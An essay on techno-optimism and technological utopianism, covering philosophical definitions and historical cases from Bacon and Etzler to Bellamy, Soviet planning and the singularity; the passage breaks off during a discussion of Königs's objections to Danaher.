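# Techno-optimism and technological utopianism

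## What do techno-optimists and technological utopians claim?

Techno-optimism is a favourable view of technology's overall effect on the world. Techno-optimists point to medicine, cheap food and the disappearance of much back-breaking labour, and many expect new inventions to deal with the problems caused by older ones. Technological utopianism is the view that advances in technology can and should bring about an ideal society, perhaps one without poverty, drudgery or even death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* traces the hopeful attitude towards technology back to Francis Bacon's story *New Atlantis* (1627), though most twentieth-century philosophers who wrote about technology were critical of it.

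Philosophers disagree about how favourable a view of technology must be to count as techno-optimism. John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism* (2022), requires a belief that technology helps the good to prevail over the bad. Peter Königs, in a reply to Danaher, requires only the belief that technology is worth having when its possible outcomes are weighted by their probability.

On either account, the claim is usually about technology as a whole. *A Critical Attitude to Technology*, Oxford University Press' summary of a textbook chapter, describes an optimist who admits that some technologies have done harm but thinks the total has brought enormous benefits. It also describes a middle position, the "critical approach", whose defenders judge each technology separately. They say a verdict on all technology is as pointless as a restaurant critic's verdict on all the restaurants in the world. Judging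 each technology separately is good advice for someone choosing between two pesticides, but it is less help to a government setting a research budget or rewriting patent law, because those decisions speed up or slow down inventions that nobody can name yet.

### What counts as technology

Most of these writers understand technology as the tools and techniques that people use to achieve their ends. A car, for instance, is a means of transport, even though it can also have cultural meaning, as in the Bruce Springsteen songs that Danaher mentions.

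Writers disagree about whether technology includes institutions such as courts, stock markets and regulators, which people also make and use to reach their ends. Ian Barbour's *Views of Technology*, a chapter from his Gifford Lectures, deliberately includes them by defining technology as organised knowledge that "ordered systems of people and machines" apply to practical tasks. The historian Jon Agar and the critic Evgeny Morozov, whom Danaher discusses, use the word only for material things. They worry that otherwise even an institution that exists to oppose technology would count as technology.

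How broadly "technology" is defined affects what the techno-optimist is claiming. A vaccine that cuts child deaths depends on a university, a source of funding and a health service that gets the doses to villages. If all of that is technology, then "technology saved the children" is almost bound to be true, but the techno-optimist is praising most of modern civilisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly criticises the philosopher Joseph Pitt's definition of technology as "humanity at work" for barely distinguishing technical action from action in general.

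If only the vial and the syringe are technology, the claim is stronger and harder to defend. People have to invent and distribute hardware, and they can put it to terrible uses; Danaher's example is the nuclear bomb. Danaher concludes that techno-optimism is most credible when it depends on good institutions for choosing and testing inventions. One can accept that conclusion under either definition, but the narrow one has the advantage of separating what the machines can do from whether anyone has arranged for them to do it well.

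### Believing and striving

In September 2019 the journalist Brad Stone asked Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, what could be done about climate change. Bezos replied that with enough ingenuity and determination "you can invent your way out of any box", that humans need to do this now, and that he was sure they would. Danaher quotes this answer as a classic example of techno-optimism. The answer combines a claim about what is possible, a call to action and a forecast.

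A forecast and a call to action need different kinds of support. A forecast is either right or wrong, and evidence about past inventions, costs and politics helps us judge which. A call to action can make sense even when success is unlikely. A mountain rescue team, for example, needs only a fair chance that the missing climber is alive to justify a search. The engineer Samuel Florman, one of Barbour's optimists, wrote that "we have no choice but to press ahead" with technology, out of compassion for the hungry and the sick. That would be a reason to try even if the forecast were fairly gloomy.

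Psychologists and philosophers have not settled whether "optimism" names the belief or the can-do attitude, according to Danaher, who treats it as a stance: a set of beliefs and attitudes that a person keeps up over time. The confusion to watch for is the slide from one to the other. Someone who wants a good outcome, and is working for it, has not yet given anybody else a reason to expect it. (Hope sits somewhere in between. To hope for a cure one must think it possible, but not likely.)

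### Optimists who are not utopians

Utopians might look like very enthusiastic optimists, but the two views come apart.

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that human life has become much better over the past 250 to 300 years on a long list of measures. Danaher treats the book as the model of optimism about humanity's record so far. Pinker's argument doesn't require that society will ever be perfect. Danaher remarks that writers of this sort can even be rather conservative, because they think present success is fragile, with climate change the most obvious threat, and want to protect what people already have.

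Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, are by contrast often optimistic only about the future. The journalist Mark O'Connell, whose survey of the movement Danaher cites, met several who were deeply pessimistic about the present. If death is a technical problem that nobody has solved, then every generation so far has lived through a disaster. Even the link between transhumanism and optimism is disputed. The philosopher Stefan Sorgner has defended a transhumanism without optimism or utopianism, and Danaher replies that a compelling transhumanism needs both and that Sorgner's own version often relies on them.

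The definition of utopianism also doesn't require believing that technology will create a utopia, only that it can and should. A utopian can therefore be pessimistic about what will happen. They may think that technology could give everyone a splendid life and that we ought to aim for it, but that we will most likely waste the chance.

In *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice*, Martin Sand (2024) reviews several accounts of an "ideal" society but declines to add his own, because narrow definitions tend to exclude visions that nearly everyone calls utopian. Krishan Kumar, working from Thomas More's *Utopia*, describes a state of impossible perfection that is yet within human reach and that reveals the faults of its author's society. Ruth Levitas, with whom Sand sympathises, defines utopia much more broadly, as an expression of the desire for a better way of living. Much of the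 argument about utopianism goes wrong because critics attack the idea of a perfect society, while defenders reply that they only promised one far better than the present.

### Gendron's four steps

The philosopher Bernard Gendron, in *Technology and the Human Condition* (1977), laid out the utopian case as a chain:

1. A revolution in technology is under way, and it is taking us out of the industrial age.
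2. In the new age, technological growth will at least be sustained.
3. That growth will bring economic scarcity to an end.
4. The end of scarcity will bring every major social evil to an end.

If all four claims are true, technology will rid the world of its major evils. Anyone who doubts that conclusion has to say which claim they doubt, and what that doubt commits them to depends a good deal on the claim.

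Technological utopians claim that computers and automation are bringing a social revolution. The sociologist Daniel Bell, in Barbour's summary, expected a "postindustrial" society in which power rests on knowledge instead of property and most people work in services. A sceptic can accept that the machines are new but argue that society is much the same, because owners and managers keep their roles and office work resembles factory work. Utopians can always point to newer technologies, as Mauritz Kop (2022) does in *Abundance and Equality*, which bases its case on ten "exponential" technologies.

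Someone who accepts the revolution may still expect growth to slow and stop, usually because energy and minerals are finite. Defenders answer, as Danaher reports, that growth depends on ideas, and that new ideas let an economy switch from one material to another. People could also stop growth deliberately. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has banned machines for fear that they would develop into a race that replaces humankind. The forecast of sustained growth therefore includes a political forecast that nobody who wants to stop growth will succeed.

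Doubts about the end of scarcity centre on what counts as "enough". The economists Stephen Millard and Ed Cornforth, in *Exploring Post-Scarcity*, define a post-scarcity society as one that can produce enough, but note that this could mean enough to survive or enough for a life of luxury. Wants may also grow with output. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that machines would largely free people from work. Robert Skidelsky (2024) notes in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair* that incomes have since risen about as Keynes foresaw, but working hours have fallen far less than he predicted. Either insatiable wants or an uneven division of the gains would explain this. Some goods, such as the only house on a lake, are also scarce by nature, so no machine could provide them to everyone.

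Kop disagrees, arguing that technology will end scarcity and that abundance is not a utopian idea. But Kop also sees a tension between abundance and equality. A society could make enough for everyone and still leave many people without it. Kop also questions whether property and patent laws that suit a world of scarcity would still make sense after scarcity ends.

The remaining step, from plenty to the end of every major evil, is the boldest of the four. A single serious evil with a cause other than scarcity is enough to reject it. Sand observes that theories of justice usually assume not only some scarcity but also human mortality, limited altruism, limited knowledge and reasonable disagreement about how to live. Abundance would remove the scarcity, but people would still die, favour their own children, misjudge each other and quarrel about religion. Barbour adds that the living standard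 of low-income families in industrial societies doubled in a generation while relative incomes hardly changed, so even inequality can persist through a great deal of growth.

Gendron himself did not accept the argument. Barbour places him among the Western Marxists and reports his view that Soviet workers were as alienated as American workers, and Soviet factories as hierarchical as American ones. In Gendron's view, democratic control of production by the workers would make technology humane. If he is right, more output alone will not make it so.

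It is also hard to find a meaning of "scarcity" that makes both of the last two steps plausible. If it means hunger and homelessness, growth may well end it, but most social evils would remain, because people who are fed and housed can still be cruel. If it means any unsatisfied want, ending it might remove most of what people fight over, but there is little reason to think growth could ever satisfy every want.

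A long chain can also be unlikely to hold even when each step is likely. If a sympathetic reader gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, assuming the steps before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

None of this seriously weakens ordinary techno-optimism. An optimist can say that growth will end famine and most disease, that envy and tyranny will continue, and that this would still be an excellent outcome.

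### Pessimism and determinism

Techno-pessimism is an unfavourable view of technology's overall effect. Techno-pessimists rarely deny that living conditions have improved. The critics in the Oxford University Press summary accept this, but they doubt that people are much better off overall or that further "techno-fixes" will cure the side effects. Optimists and pessimists are often judging the same technologies. Skidelsky, for example, pairs relief from work with the threat of human uselessness, freedom of thought with thought control, and longer, healthier lives with man-made disaster.

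Technological determinism is a separate view, that at least some technological development lies beyond human control. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, describes a "hard" version in which technology advances with little resistance from society or governments. Barbour distinguishes milder versions, in which technological systems have strong tendencies that enough committed people could partly counteract.

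A technological determinist can be optimistic or pessimistic about where technology leads. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul was pessimistic. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, recounts his argument that "technique", meaning machines and every rational method for doing things efficiently, had outgrown human control and threatened human freedom, even if people could still govern single technologies. The writer Kevin Kelly also thinks technology has its own momentum, and describes it as a kind of superorganism he calls the Technium, but he is one of technology's best-known enthusiasts.

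People who reject technological determinism also divide into optimists and pessimists. Florman insisted that technology is the product of human choice and was optimistic about it. Barbour notes that others accept that societies have choices but expect greed to spoil them. The Mercatus Center's essay is therefore wrong to treat "cyber-utopianism" and similar labels as mere variants of determinism. Danaher does suspect that optimists lean towards determinism. This makes sense because, if people are unreliable, a good outcome is easier to predict when they don't control it.

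### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Because the definition is based on effects, a system could meet it without being conscious or resembling a person. Even a system that outscored every human on every test would not meet it until it had changed society that much.

AI of this kind would strengthen most of the steps in Gendron's chain. It would be a revolution by definition. If machines could also do research, growth would no longer depend on human inventors, and if they could do most other work, labour would no longer be scarce. Disease and poverty might decline far faster than they have so far, which is why the best outcomes look so much better with transformative AI than without it. AI would do much less to support the step from abundance to the end of every social evil, because people would still have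 to agree on how to use the machines.

The same abilities could also do more harm. A system that can design medicines may be able to design pathogens, and rulers who no longer need other people's labour have less reason to care about their consent. Danaher observes that automating technologies such as AI may be better understood as substitutes for human agency than as tools of it. A substitute might pursue ends that its makers did not choose, a danger that older machines hardly posed. The worst cases are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

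With earlier technologies, an optimist could usually count on society to notice its mistakes, if slowly. Barbour recalls that shipyard workers breathed in asbestos in the early 1940s and that the extra deaths became evident only in the late 1960s. That delay was terrible, but people were still there to count the dead and change the rules. After an extinction nobody would be, so a person can consistently think transformative AI will probably go well and still not want anyone to build it.

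## Where did the belief in a technological utopia come from, and what became of its promises?

Bacon's *New Atlantis* describes an island whose most admired institution is Salomon's House, a research college where fellows work on prolonging life, preserving food, flying and travelling under water. Bacon did not say when any of this would happen or how seventeenth-century England could achieve it. He did see, as many later utopians did not, that some inventions might need to be kept secret. The fellows meet to decide which ones to publish, and they withhold some even from the state. The founders of the Royal Society took Salomon's House as a model in the 1660s, and most of the inventions on Bacon's list were eventually developed.

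The mathematician Condorcet turned the hope into a forecast in his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*. He wrote it in 1793 and 1794, while hiding from the French revolutionary government, and died in prison before it was published. He expected knowledge to accumulate, schools to spread it and better-informed citizens to make better laws. He also predicted that inequality would shrink within and between nations, and that human life would lengthen without any limit that one could name. Life expectancy in France has since risen from roughly thirty years to over eighty. His prediction about equality was less accurate. Slavery and the colonial empires, both of which he condemned, did end, but the income gap between rich and poor nations widened enormously in the century after his death.

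### Etzler's paradise

Unlike Bacon and Condorcet, John Adolphus Etzler set a deadline for utopia. He was a shoemaker's son from Mühlhausen in central Germany. Stoll (2008) writes in *The Great Delusion* that Prussian police jailed him for urging his neighbours to emigrate. In 1831 he and John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, led a group of emigrants to America. The two men quarrelled before the ship docked. Antoni (2013) recounts in *A Counterfeit Utopia* that Roebling still admired Etzler's mind and heart but found him stubborn, offensive to everybody and no businessman.

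Two years later, in Pittsburgh, Etzler published *The Paradise within the Reach of All Men, without Labour*. It begins with a promise to show "the means for creating a paradise within ten years". People would have everything they wanted without work or payment. They would live in palaces, travel 1,000 miles in a day, cover the ocean with floating islands and live far longer than before, though not forever.

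Etzler knew that no machine can create power, and he thought inventors of perpetual-motion machines were wasting their time. So he looked for power that already existed. His estimate for wind goes like this:

1. Sailing ships and Dutch windmills suggest that 100 square feet of surface facing the wind yields at least one horsepower on average.
2. A wall of sails 200 feet high and a mile long (he rounded the mile to 5,000 feet) has a million square feet, so it yields 10,000 horsepower.
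3. A horse does the work of ten men, and men need half their time for rest, so the wall replaces 200,000 men.
4. One such wall for each of the Earth's 200 million square miles would do the work of 40 trillion men. That is 80,000 times as much as the 500 million able workers he thought were alive.

Etzler's estimate comes to about 1,500 terawatts in modern units, or some 75 times humanity's energy use today. It is too high, mainly because each row of sails would slow the wind for the rows behind it. Etzler thought a mile between rows was enough to prevent this. But his conclusion that wind power is abundant holds even if his figure is a hundred times too high, since one per cent of it would be 15 terawatts, most of what the world now uses.

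Etzler's estimate of tidal power was worse. He valued a ten-foot tide over 300,000 square miles of shallow sea off North America at the labour of 72 billion men, or about 2 terawatts, which is roughly half of what all the tides on Earth dissipate. He also proposed using mirrors to focus sunlight on boilers and raise steam. Because wind is irregular, he would use it to pump water up to a high pond, then let the water fall onto a wheel whenever someone needed power. Engineers now build wind farms, solar stations with fields of mirrors, and pumped-water storage on the same principles.

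Etzler drew a bad inference from these numbers. He wrote that once readers accepted that there was enough power, the only remaining question was how to apply it, which he considered secondary. The sea contains an enormous quantity of gold, but it has made nobody rich, because collecting the gold costs more than it is worth. In a notice that Libertarian Labyrinth's *John Adolphus Etzler and Andreas Bernardus Smolnikar* reprints, Etzler claimed to have proved that all stationary machinery could run on "a power that costs nothing", although the windmills, ponds and ropes needed to use the free wind would cost money.

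His financial plan was no better. He wanted to sell shares at twenty dollars each and found a first community of 3,000 to 4,000 people with $200,000 to $300,000. Five years later the fund was to hold $200 million, so it would have had to almost quadruple every year.

Etzler was more careful about the social effects of machinery. He warned that if a few individuals owned such machines, the price of labour would sink almost to nothing and violence would follow, so he wanted a large association to own them. The plan appealed to British socialists, a connection that Roesch (2023) examines in *Owen and the Engineers*. Robert Owen, a cotton manufacturer turned reformer, wanted machines to shorten the working day but had watched them put skilled men out of work. Etzler offered Owen's followers machines that the workers would own.

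### The fate of the machines

Etzler's main machine was the Satellite. Twelve windmills would fill a raised reservoir, and the water would fall 100 feet onto a wheel. The wheel would pull long ropes that dragged an iron frame round a pivot in a spiral. With the right attachments, the frame would plough, sow, reap, fell trees and dig canals. Etzler promised that three or four men could farm 20,000 acres with the machine.

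The first trial of Etzler's machine took place in Pennsylvania in 1844. Andreas Smolnikar, a former Benedictine monk who believed that spirits had chosen him to announce a universal republic, provided the land and labour. The machine broke when the helpers started it. Etzler blamed wooden parts that should have been iron, according to IAPSOP's *A New, Straight, Easy and Short Road to the Summit*.

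The second trial, near Oxford on 22 September 1845, drew a crowd of 800. The mechanic in charge could not follow the whole design, so he built a version only four feet wide and pulled it with a steam engine. The windmills and the reservoir were missing, so the trial could not test the part of the plan that was supposed to make power free.

Accounts of what the machine did that week conflict. According to IAPSOP, it chewed up a few yards of dirt. Stoll writes that it moved at less than three miles an hour and that nobody disputed that it ploughed eighty acres in three days. That number is hard to believe. Even at three miles an hour, a machine ploughing a strip four feet wide would cover about an acre and a half per hour. Eighty acres would take some 55 hours without a stop, and the engineer let off the steam on the first afternoon. The figure must be exaggerated unless the working parts were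 much wider than the frame.

Etzler missed the trial because he was in Venezuela, negotiating for land. More than 1,500 people had bought shares in his Tropical Emigration Society, and about 250 of them sailed there in 1845. They ended up on a beach with few provisions. Some died of hunger or disease, most survivors moved to Trinidad, and by 1846 the settlement had failed.

### Thoreau's reply

Henry David Thoreau's review of Etzler's book, *Paradise (to be) Regained*, appeared in the *United States Magazine, and Democratic Review* in November 1843, according to Digital Thoreau's *A Note on the Text*. The ten years were up by then, and Thoreau observed drily that there were "no signs of Eden yet", because there were no funds to begin.

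Thoreau checked some of Etzler's engineering. He doubted that 100 square feet of sail would yield one horsepower, since a loaded wagon with a sail of that size would not get as far in a year as a horse would pull it. This objection is weak, because a wagon with a sail is a poor way to use wind. He also caught a real mistake. Etzler had used averages for the wind and the tide but the extreme height for the waves, which made the waves a hundred times as powerful as the wind that raises them.

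Thoreau thought the human difficulty was "infinitely harder" than the mechanical one. People already had plenty of wind and did little with it, and persuading them to do more might stretch Etzler's ten years to ten thousand. He also objected that Etzler wanted only comfort and pleasure. Thoreau thought moral reform had to come first, and that it would make the machines unnecessary.

Thoreau's point about persuasion holds up well, because a plan that needs thousands of strangers to cooperate has to explain why they would. His point about moral reform is much less convincing. Morally reformed people would still have to drain marshes, and his assurance that love can "feed without meat" is no more practical than Etzler's floating islands. He also gave no dates or quantities, so nobody could check his claims the way he checked Etzler's.

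Historians have drawn different lessons from Etzler and Owen. Stoll sees Etzler as an ancestor of everyone who expects endless economic growth: "if Etzler was crazy, so are we." Gregory Claeys, a historian of early socialism, has argued that Owen and his contemporaries were in one way less utopian than Karl Marx, because they tried their ideas in real communities. Stoll is right that Etzler recognised no limits (he thought the Earth could feed a trillion people). But the abundance of energy was the soundest part of Etzler's case, and people can expect much more growth without expecting it to be endless.

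### Bellamy and the American utopians

In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), a Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes up in 2000. The state is the only employer, and everyone serves in an "industrial army" from age 21 to 45. They all receive the same yearly income, which they spend with a "credit card". Live music comes into the home by telephone at any hour. This society came about peacefully, as companies merged into ever larger trusts until the nation took over the last one. Machinery makes the abundance possible, but everyone shares in it because industry is publicly owned.

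Edward Bellamy insisted in a later postscript that he meant *Looking Backward*, his novel set in the year 2000, as a serious forecast. Readers founded well over a hundred clubs to promote his programme. By 2000, Americans had the credit cards and music at any hour that he had predicted, and several times the income of their great-grandparents. He had also predicted that everyone would receive an equal income, but American incomes were nowhere near equal.

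Historians disagree about whether Bellamy's Boston would have been a good place to live. Arthur Lipow, in *Authoritarian Socialism in America* (1982), treats the industrial army as a blueprint for rule by officials. John Thomas, in *Alternative America* (1983), places Bellamy among radicals who were trying to rescue an older democratic ideal from the corporations. The text supports Lipow, since serving members of the industrial army cannot vote for its commander.

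Howard Segal's *Technological Utopianism in American Culture* (1985) studies twenty-five Americans who published visions of this kind between 1883 and 1933. Apart from Bellamy, most of them are forgotten. King Camp Gillette, who later made a fortune from safety razors, proposed in 1894 to gather most of the country's population into one giant city powered by Niagara Falls. Segal mainly argues that these people shared the ordinary American belief that progress meant technological progress, and took it further than most Americans did, rather than rebelling against their culture. Such visions later lost their appeal, perhaps because electric light and fast transport had become normal and city life was still full of trouble.

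### Engineers in charge

The last of Segal's writers, Harold Loeb, belonged to the Technocracy movement, which became a craze in the United States in the winter of 1932–33. Its leader, Howard Scott, argued that an economy based on prices could not cope with the abundance that machines produced and would soon collapse. He wanted engineers to run the continent's industry and replace money with certificates for units of energy. He claimed that adults would then need to work only about sixteen hours a week and could retire at 45.

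The craze faded within months, after reporters found that Scott had inflated his credentials. Some historians have thought that Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal drew the movement's supporters away. William Akin, in *Technocracy and the American Dream* (1977), blames the technocrats themselves for never working out a political route to power. Akin's explanation fits the plan better, since Scott could say how many hours of work the economy needed but not why owners, unions and voters would hand it over to him. He was right that machines would raise output per hour, which has since grown several times over, but the sixteen-hour week hasn't arrived.

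### The Soviet version

In the Soviet Union, the utopians held power. Lenin declared in 1920 that communism was Soviet government plus the electrification of the whole country, and his planners called for thirty regional power stations within ten to fifteen years. By official figures, the country passed their target for electricity output in about 1931, within the planned period. Meanwhile, the state was seizing grain from the peasants to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery, and millions of people starved in the famine of 1932 and 1933.

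Under Nikita Khrushchev's party programme of 1961, the Soviet Union was to overtake the United States in output per person by 1970 and have communism largely in place by 1980, with free housing and public transport. Soviet output per person never came close to the American level. Soviet scientists proposed a national computer network to help plan the economy, which the mathematician Viktor Glushkov promoted from 1962. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), Benjamin Peters attributes the network's failure mostly to ministries fighting over money and control, and much less to the computers.

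Historians also differ over when Soviet utopianism ended. Richard Stites, in *Revolutionary Dreams* (1989), describes a decade of experiments in communal living and art that Stalin crushed. Stephen Kotkin, in *Magnetic Mountain* (1995), regards Stalin's industrial cities as also a utopian project. They differ partly because Stites writes about what enthusiasts tried for themselves and Kotkin about what the state built.

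### The Californian Ideology

In 1995, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two media theorists in London, gave the name "the Californian Ideology" to a set of beliefs they found around Silicon Valley and *Wired* magazine. It combined the hippies' dislike of authority with the entrepreneurs' faith in free markets. Its believers expected computer networks to let individuals get round governments and large corporations, and everyone to become both free and rich. Barbrook and Cameron replied that public money had paid for much of the technology, including the internet, and that the believers said little about people too poor to take part.

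In 1997 Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden predicted in *Wired* that new technology and open markets would bring twenty-five years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment. But they also listed ten things that could spoil the forecast, including a global plague.

Evgeny Morozov's *The Net Delusion* (2011) is the best-known criticism of the political half of the promise. Morozov defined "cyber-utopianism" as a naive belief that online communication sets people free, combined with a refusal to see its drawbacks. One drawback is that governments can use the internet too. After the Iranian protests of 2009, which Western journalists had called a Twitter revolution, the authorities used photographs from the internet to identify protesters. Within weeks of the book's publication, crowds who had organised partly on Facebook helped to topple Egypt's president, which seemed to refute Morozov,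 but two years later the army was back in power. Morozov's evidence shows only that the internet helps whoever uses it well, not that it favours dictators, but this is enough to refute the original claim.

The technical side went better than almost anyone had hoped. The internet grew from about 16 million users in 1995 to more than five billion now.

Barbrook and Cameron thought it odd that hippies and businessmen shared a creed. Fred Turner, in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), finds it much less odd, because the part of the counterculture that moved to communes had always distrusted politics and put its faith in tools and shared consciousness. It therefore had few beliefs to give up when personal computers arrived.

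### What kind of failure?

Few of these promises failed because the machines were impossible. The Satellite did, and Soviet industry never produced what Khrushchev had promised. But trains were covering Etzler's 1,000 miles a day before the end of the nineteenth century, and an aeroplane can get from pole to pole in far less than the fortnight he allowed. More often, the utopians predicted the invention correctly but misjudged what people would do with it. In Gendron's chain, the step that usually fails is the last one, from plenty to the end of social evils.

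Bellamy's defenders can answer that his forecast was wrong but his proposal was never tested, because Americans never nationalised their industries. The Soviet Union did, but under a dictatorship that Bellamy would hardly have accepted. This is a fair defence of the proposal, but not of the date he set, because predicting when utopia will arrive also means predicting that people will agree to it by then.

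Judgments of technological utopianism are also subject to a selection effect, because predictions that come true tend not to be remembered as utopian. In 1806 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Edward Jenner, who had developed the smallpox vaccine, that future nations would know of the disease only from history. That must have sounded fairly utopian at the time, but the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

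### From the Extropians to the singularity

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. The organised movement began in California in 1988, when the philosophers Max More and Tom Bell started the magazine *Extropy*. Their Extropians wanted to abolish ageing, enhance the mind and expand into space, and they shared the Californian distrust of central planning. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, saying that its mission was essentially complete, although ageing had not been abolished.

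In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote that he expected the means of creating superhuman intelligence to exist within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the singularity because he thought nobody could predict what would come after it. He thought human extinction was one possible outcome, and that competition would make the event very hard to prevent.

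In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a much more cheerful account of the singularity. He argued that information technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, with people merging with their machines and escaping ageing along the way. He kept both dates in a 2024 sequel. Reviewers disagree about how accurate his earlier predictions were, and neither date has passed yet.

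Scholars disagree about how old this hope is. Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist philosopher, traces it to the Enlightenment and counts Bacon and Condorcet among its forerunners. David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), finds its source in the Christian expectation of a restored paradise, and Stoll similarly derives the modern idea of progress from the biblical belief that history has a direction. Religious and technological hopes could easily mix, as they did for Smolnikar, who hoped that Etzler's plough would prove the existence of spirits. A forecast's religious or scientific origins do not determine whether it is true.

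Etzler needed thousands of people to buy shares, emigrate and cooperate, and Bellamy needed a whole nation to agree. Kurzweil's version would require persuading far fewer people, if machines can improve themselves and then do the rest of the work. That would remove much of Thoreau's objection, but it would also mean that most people need not be asked whether they want the result.

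## How do Danaher and Königs define techno-optimism?

Etzler and Kurzweil count as techno-optimists on any sensible definition, because both forecast a splendid life for everyone and neither showed much doubt. It is harder to classify a nurse who thinks modern medicine has made a miserable world somewhat less miserable, or an engineer who expects AI to cure most diseases but sees a one in five chance that it will kill everybody. On Danaher's definition, the engineer is probably a techno-optimist and the nurse is not. In *What is Techno-Optimism?*, Königs (2022) defends a definition that reverses these classifications.

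Danaher calls his analysis "ameliorative", meaning that he looks for the concept of techno-optimism that would best serve the debate, even if it fits everyday speech less well. He starts from pessimism, which philosophers have analysed more often than optimism, and treats the two as opposite ends of one spectrum.

### From pessimism to optimism

Prescott (2012), in *What Pessimism Is*, defines pessimism as a stance marked by the belief that the bad prevails over the good. Much of the paper distinguishes pessimism from similar views. Fatalists think the future is beyond human control, but that future could still be good. Cynics think people are essentially bad, whereas a pessimist can think well of people and blame the climate or bad luck. A pessimist doesn't have to believe in decline either, since things may be bad and stay bad. The one view that rules out pessimism is that nothing is really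 good or bad, because then the bad can't prevail over the good.

Danaher defines optimism as the view that the good prevails over the bad. Optimists may be fatalists or cynics, and they need not expect any improvement. Techno-optimists add that technology plays a key role in ensuring that the good prevails. Danaher deliberately leaves "key role" vague to cover both those who think technology is enough by itself and those who think it only helps a lot.

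The name "preponderance account" comes from Margaret Boden, who described optimism as belief in a "preponderance of good over evil, happiness over misery". In *Optimism*, Boden (1966) thought optimism had lost its intellectual respectability, and quoted Condorcet's prophecy of a sun that shines only on free men as the kind of passage that had come to embarrass people. She also saw that optimism requires judging the predicted world to be good, as well as predicting it. Marx claimed to describe historical necessity and to have no concern with morals. Boden wrote that if we believe him, we can't call him an optimist, whatever he predicted.

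Danaher borrows less from Prescott than their shared vocabulary suggests. Prescott holds that people can be pessimistic only about an outcome they care about and would experience as a loss. His example is David Hume, who argued while working in his study that much of what people hope to know is out of reach, but could no longer take the argument to heart after dining and playing backgammon. Prescott says Hume was a pessimist only while the conclusion mattered to him, and a sceptic the rest of the time.

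Danaher keeps the word "stance" but drops the condition that the optimist must care about the outcome. He is mostly interested in impersonal optimism, which concerns humanity or its successors rather than the optimist's own life. Someone who calculates that the good will prevail thanks to technology, but doesn't much care, seems to meet his definition. Danaher could answer that this person has a belief rather than a stance, but the argument he constructs for techno-optimism has no premise about caring, only premises about facts, values, evaluation and technology.

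Other researchers care much more about what lies behind the belief. Aalto University's *What counts as rational in debates about technology is political* describes how the researcher Johanna Ahola-Launonen sorts optimists and pessimists into twelve "Enlightenment" and "Romantic" variants. She finds that some forecasters who insist they are just following the science also draw on Romantic ideas of redemption and salvation. She may well be right, but drawing on these ideas doesn't affect whether they are optimists by Danaher's or Königs's definition.

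### Strong, moderate and weak forms

Danaher's techno-optimists can disagree about a great deal. Some think the good prevails now and some think it will prevail later. (Someone who thinks it prevailed only in a past golden age is a pessimist.) They also differ over how far the good prevails, how certain this is, and how large a part technology plays. Danaher combines the last three into a table, which in substance runs as follows:

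| Form | How far the good prevails | How certain this is | Technology's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long way | Certain, or even necessary | Both necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More likely than not | Important |
| Weak | Only just | Possible | Important, but neither decisive nor sufficient |

The rows are only illustrations, and a person can be strong in one column and weak in another. Someone might think that a magnificent future has only a slim chance of happening and that only technology could bring it about. That person is strong on distance, weak on certainty and near the top on technology's part.

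The definition in the bottom row allows someone to be both an optimist and a pessimist. It is usually possible both that the good will narrowly prevail and that it won't, so someone who gives each outcome 50% would be a weak optimist and, since pessimism is the mirror image, a weak pessimist. This is awkward if optimism and pessimism are opposite ends of a spectrum. Danaher admits that one may doubt whether a mere possibility can sustain optimism. He keeps the weak form because a possibility gives some reason for hope and action, though it would be clearer to call that attitude hope.

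### The weekly ice cream

Danaher considers and rejects an obvious alternative, the improvement account. On this account, techno-optimists think technology makes the world better than it was, or than it would have been without it.

He starts with optimism in general and argues against defining it by comparing the world with alternatives. Under such a definition, someone who believes the world is very good but could have been slightly better could count as a pessimist, which seems perverse. There are also too many alternatives to choose from. Our world is better than one in which the Cuban missile crisis ended in nuclear war, and worse than one in which nobody took up smoking, so a person could become an optimist or a pessimist just by changing the comparison.

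If life is mostly bad, and the only change in the future is that each of us gets one extra ice cream a week, the future is better than the present, but that is hardly a reason for optimism. A defender of the improvement account will want to say that the improvement must be substantial. Danaher asks how much that is, since any number, whether ten times better or a hundred, looks arbitrary. He suggests that the least arbitrary meaning of "substantial" is "enough for the good to prevail", which would turn the improvement account into his own.

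The worry about comparisons is much weaker for techno-optimism than for optimism in general, because the natural comparison is a world without technology. That is still vague, since it doesn't specify whether the missing technology is antibiotics or fire, but it does stop people from picking whichever alternative suits them.

The ice cream objection is better, but it also works against the preponderance account. Suppose we could measure these things, and the world contains 999 units of good and 1,000 of bad. The weekly ice cream adds two units of good, so the good now prevails by one unit, and the ice cream machine has played a key role in ensuring it. Now suppose the world contains 400 units of good and 1,000 of bad, and a new vaccine adds 500 units of good. The bad still prevails by 100 units. Someone who believes the first case describes our world is therefore a techno-optimist, if a weak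 one, while someone who believes the second does is not. Any definition with a cut-off will have this problem, because it counts a tiny improvement that crosses the line but not a huge one that falls short.

### Königs's objections

Königs replied within weeks of the paper's appearance. He accepts much of it but not the definition, and he has three objections.

Königs thinks someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world a much better place is plainly a techno-optimist, whatever she believes about the overall balance of good and bad. She may never have thought about that balance. On Danaher's account, we would need to know what she believes about it before we could classify her.

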